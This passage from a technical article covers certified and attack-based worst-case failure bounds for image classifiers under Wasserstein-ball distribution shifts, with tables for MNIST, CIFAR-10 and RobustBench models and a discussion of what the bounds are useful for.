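This gives 0.50 for relu_9_200, the value in the illustration. With clean error, the worst case becomes e + (1 − e)Φ(s + Φ⁻¹(δ/D)). The table applies this formula to three networks, with the budget in brightness levels:

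| Network | Clean error | Mean distance when correct | Log-spread | Worst case, budget of 0.1 levels | Worst case, budget of 1 level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| relu_9_200 | 4.3% | 0.072 | 0.50 | 6% | 18% |
| net_256x2 | 0.5% | 0.037 | 0.39 | 3% | 20% |
| nn | 25.5% | 0.030 | 0.66 | 31% | 55% |

With the smaller budget, net_256x2 does better than relu_9_200 because it makes fewer mistakes to begin with. With the larger budget, relu_9_200 does slightly better because its distances are about twice as large, but a two-point difference is too small to trust in a fitted curve. The column for 0.1 levels depends heavily on the most fragile few percent of images, where the log-normal fit is least reliable.

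Unsolved images can raise the certified bound much more than one would expect from the mean. On the PGD-trained, fully connected CIFAR-10 network, 82 of 100 test images were misclassified or unsolved, so the certified bound exceeds 82% at every positive budget. It reaches 100% at a budget of about 0.001, a quarter of a brightness level.

### What current certified accuracies imply

For networks trained for verification, the bounds stay informative at larger budgets. The bound based only on a certified accuracy a at radius ε becomes vacuous at a budget of aε. The next table applies the formulas for certified and attacked accuracy to the networks from Melis and colleagues (2026). In each range, attacks give the lower end and proofs give the upper end. Budgets are again in brightness levels.

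| Dataset and training radius | Worst case, budget of 0.1 levels | Worst case, budget of 1 level | Vacuous from |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 1.1–1.9% | 1.5–5.4% | 25 levels |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 1.3–6.2% | 2.5–7.3% | 72 levels |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 26–40% | 32–85% | 1.3 levels |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 48–65% | 59–77% | 2.9 levels |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 69–82% | 69–100% | 0.3 levels |

The MNIST bounds are informative at both budgets. On CIFAR-10, most of the failure probability comes from clean error, which is 21% for the first network and 46% for the second. SortNet's higher certified accuracy of 40.39% at 8/255 would raise the budget at which the bound becomes vacuous only from 2.9 to 3.2 levels.

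A full list of verified lower bounds could narrow these ranges, especially for the first CIFAR-10 network at a budget of one level.

### How these budgets compare with real shifts

The size of some common shifts follows directly from the definition of the Wasserstein distance. Suppose every image becomes c brightness levels brighter and no pixel reaches its maximum. Matching each image to its brighter version moves it an l-infinity distance of c. No other plan has a smaller average distance, because every plan must raise the average brightness across all images by c, and moving an image a distance d raises its average brightness by at most d. The size of the shift is therefore exactly c levels.

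Brightening all images by just ten levels, about 4% of the range, is enough to make the bound vacuous for the certified CIFAR-10 networks and some of the ordinary MNIST networks. With a budget of that size, the bound for the two certified MNIST networks at least stays below 1.

Random noise is larger in the l-infinity norm than its standard deviation suggests, because the norm measures only the largest change. If each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image receives independent noise with a standard deviation of one level, the largest change is typically about 3.7 levels. When the images in the sample are farther apart than twice the size of the noise, each noisy image is closest to its own original, so matching each one to its original is an optimal transport plan. This noise is barely visible, but it is a larger shift than either certified CIFAR-10 network can tolerate.

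Small camera movements produce larger l-infinity distances. Shifting a handwritten digit sideways by one pixel can turn a black pixel at the edge of a stroke white, a change of nearly 255 levels. A person would hardly notice the shift, but its l-infinity distance is close to the maximum. New content also produces large distances, because two drawings of different digits usually have some pixel that is almost white in one and almost black in the other. Replacing 1% of a collection with unfamiliar drawings can therefore move the collection by a Wasserstein distance of up to 0.01, or 2.5 levels.

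A shift fits into a small budget more easily if it affects few inputs. If one image in a thousand becomes ten levels brighter, the average change is only 0.01 levels. Current bounds are therefore informative only for tiny changes to all inputs or moderate changes to very few.

### The distance between a sample and its source

Even without any shift, a test sample can be far from the population it came from. In a simple model, each input has k independent coordinates, uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and we draw N inputs. At most a fraction (2r)<sup>k</sup> of the population is within l-infinity distance r of any given sampled input, so at most N(2r)<sup>k</sup> is within r of at least one of them.

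With ten coordinates and 10,000 sampled inputs, at most 10,000 × 0.3<sup>10</sup>, or 6%, of the population is within 0.15 of a sampled input. The other 94% or more is farther away, so the Wasserstein distance between the sample and the population is at least 0.94 × 0.15 = 0.14. Reducing it to 0.01 would take more than 10<sup>15</sup> inputs. With 784 coordinates, the number of pixels in an MNIST image, the distance for 10,000 inputs is at least 0.48.

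Real images do not vary this freely, so the numbers are only a rough guide. Still, 0.14 is more than twice the largest budget the ordinary MNIST networks can tolerate. A ball around the sample that is large enough to contain the population can therefore give a vacuous bound even before we allow for any shift.

Hoeffding's inequality avoids this problem when we fix the cut-off distance in advance, because its correction does not grow with the number of coordinates. However, it does not help us choose the budget. In the model with ten coordinates, two separate samples of 10,000 inputs from the same population would typically also be at least 0.14 apart, so comparing a test sample with a deployment sample would suggest a large shift even when there is none. A small budget has to come from knowledge of what changed, such as a sensor's specification.

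### Loose bounds and strong adversaries

A high certified bound can have two causes. If the attacks give a much lower figure than the proofs, the verified lower bounds may be too small, and more verification could help. If the two figures are close, the bound is nearly exact, and only a better classifier or a smaller set of allowed shifts can lower it.

The CIFAR-10 network trained at 8/255 is mostly in the second situation. At a budget of 0.1 levels, its worst case is between 48% and 65%, so even perfect verification would lower the upper bound by at most about 17 points. For its adversarially trained teacher, the attacks and the clean error show only that the worst case is at least 28%. The teacher may well be the better classifier here, but nobody can prove it, because without any proven radii its upper bound is 100%.

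A nearly exact bound can still be far above the failure rate in practice, because in the worst case the inputs to move are selected to cause the most failures, and each moves in the most harmful direction. Suppose a linear classifier has 3,072 input coordinates and every input is at an l2 distance of 1 from the boundary. With a budget of 0.1, the worst-case failure rate is exactly 10%. Adding random noise with an average l2 size of 0.1 also gives a distribution in the Wasserstein ball, but the noise is spread over all coordinates, so its component towards the boundary has a standard deviation of only 0.0018. The distance to the boundary is more than 500 times that size, so practically no input fails.

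The 10% is a correct answer to a question about an adversary. It would be a very bad forecast of the effect of noise.

### Attacking a whole distribution

For larger networks, the best evidence on the worst case comes from attacks. Le and colleagues tested 18 models from the public RobustBench collection: ten for CIFAR-10, four for CIFAR-100 and four for ImageNet. They measured input changes in the l-infinity norm and allowed changes of up to 8/255 for the CIFAR models and 4/255 for the ImageNet models.

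For each correctly classified image, their attack picks the highest-scoring wrong labels (three for CIFAR-10, five for CIFAR-100 and ten for ImageNet) and takes up to 16 steps towards each label, with a step length of a quarter of the budget. When the label changes, the attack bisects the last step eight times and keeps the closest failure found. A linear program then allocates the mass within the budget, so the resulting error rate is a lower bound on the worst case.

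Le and colleagues also varied the order p of the transport, from p = 1, the limit on the average change used so far, to p = ∞, which limits every change separately. The table gives the lowest accuracy that any of the attacks reached:

| Model | Clean accuracy | p = ∞ | p = 2 | p = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Wide ResNet-94-16 | 93.68% | 73.82% | 42.57% | 28.53% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 84.59% | 55.54% | 25.19% | 12.89% |
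| CIFAR-10, undefended Wide ResNet-28-10 | 94.78% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 65.45% | 27.68% | 4.09% | 0.00% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 52.92% | 25.26% | 2.65% | 0.00% |

The Wide ResNet-94-16 classifies almost three quarters of the images correctly when each image may change by up to 8/255. When the limit applies only to the average change, its accuracy falls to 28.53%, so its worst-case failure probability is at least 71%. Across all ten CIFAR-10 models, average accuracy under the new attack is 17.97% at p = 1 and 29.52% at p = 2.

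An accuracy of zero at p = 1 means that the attacks could move every image into its failure region within the budget. The mean distance to failure is then no larger than the budget, so by the vacuity criterion no verifier can give an informative bound for these three models at this budget. We don't know whether an informative bound is possible for the Wide ResNet-94-16. The study gives no certified bounds, so that model's worst case could be anywhere between 71% and 100%.

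The attack that is strongest at a fixed radius is not necessarily strongest when images share a perturbation budget. AutoAttack gave the lowest accuracy at p = ∞, the fixed-radius case, on all three models Le and colleagues tested it on. At p = 1 on the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, it left accuracy at 18.93% and took 104 minutes, while the new attack left 12.89% and took four. Finding a closer failure within a fixed ball does not lower accuracy further, but under a shared budget the distance saved on one image can be used to move another. For the same reason, adding bisection to the four other attacks lowered average accuracy by 3 to 20 points at p = 1 and p = 2, and by at most two points at p = ∞.

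The new attack was not always the strongest. On the CIFAR-100 ResNet-18 at p = 1, it left accuracy at 2.03%, while an earlier distributional attack reduced it to zero. The new attack's 16 steps can move an image at most four times the budget from the original, which may explain why some images were still classified correctly.

### What the bounds are good for

These bounds suit a well-understood sensor whose readings drift slightly. For the MNIST network trained at radius 0.1 and a camera whose images change by at most one brightness level on average, the certified failure bound is 5.4%, or 6.6% with Hoeffding's correction for a test set of 10,000 images. The bound requires only a limit on the drift's average size, not a model of the drift. It holds whether the drift affects all images equally or only a few strongly, even if it hits the most fragile images in the worst direction.

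If we know that no image changes by more than one level, we don't need the Wasserstein ball. The same network is provably right on 98.53% of the test images under any change of up to 25 levels, so at most 1.5% can fail. The Wasserstein bound is useful when some images may change much more than others and we know only the average change.

Bounds can also show which of two models is safer, even when neither bound is a realistic forecast. At a budget of 0.1 levels, the worst-case failure rate is at most 40% for the CIFAR-10 network trained at 2/255 and at least 48% for the one trained at 8/255. The first network is therefore safer against this adversary, and the formulas give the same order for every budget below 0.3 levels. At a budget of one level, the ranges overlap, so the bounds don't show which network is safer.

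Comparing worst-case losses instead is risky, because the network with the lower loss can be the less accurate one. Under the distributional attack, one of Le and colleagues' trained CIFAR-10 networks had both a higher accuracy and a higher cross-entropy loss than a ResNet-18 for all three values of p.

The budget also affects which classifier is best. Ho-Nguyen and Wright prove that for a very small budget, the best classifier makes the fewest mistakes on the sample and, among classifiers that tie, has the largest minimum distance to failure over its correctly classified inputs. At larger budgets, the best classifier maximises the average distance to failure over a group of the most fragile inputs. A larger budget is usually more sensible, since the choice of model to deploy should rarely depend on one unusual input.

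### Where other evidence is better

The floor makes a Wasserstein bound unsuitable for claims about very rare failures, however good the verifier is. Such claims need a narrower description of the possible shifts, such as a limit on each individual change or a specific model of the noise. This gives up the main attraction of the Wasserstein ball, that it requires so few assumptions.

Changes in class proportions also need separate evidence. A hospital that starts to see more patients with a rare disease can have a higher error rate even if no image changes.

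When labelled data from deployment are available, testing on them is usually more informative than a Wasserstein bound. If a classifier makes no mistakes on 299 randomly chosen deployment inputs, its failure probability there is below 1% with 95% confidence, however large the shift is in any norm. But this test covers only the shift that has already happened. A Wasserstein bound also covers future shifts, as long as they stay within a budget that is small compared with the mean distance to failure.
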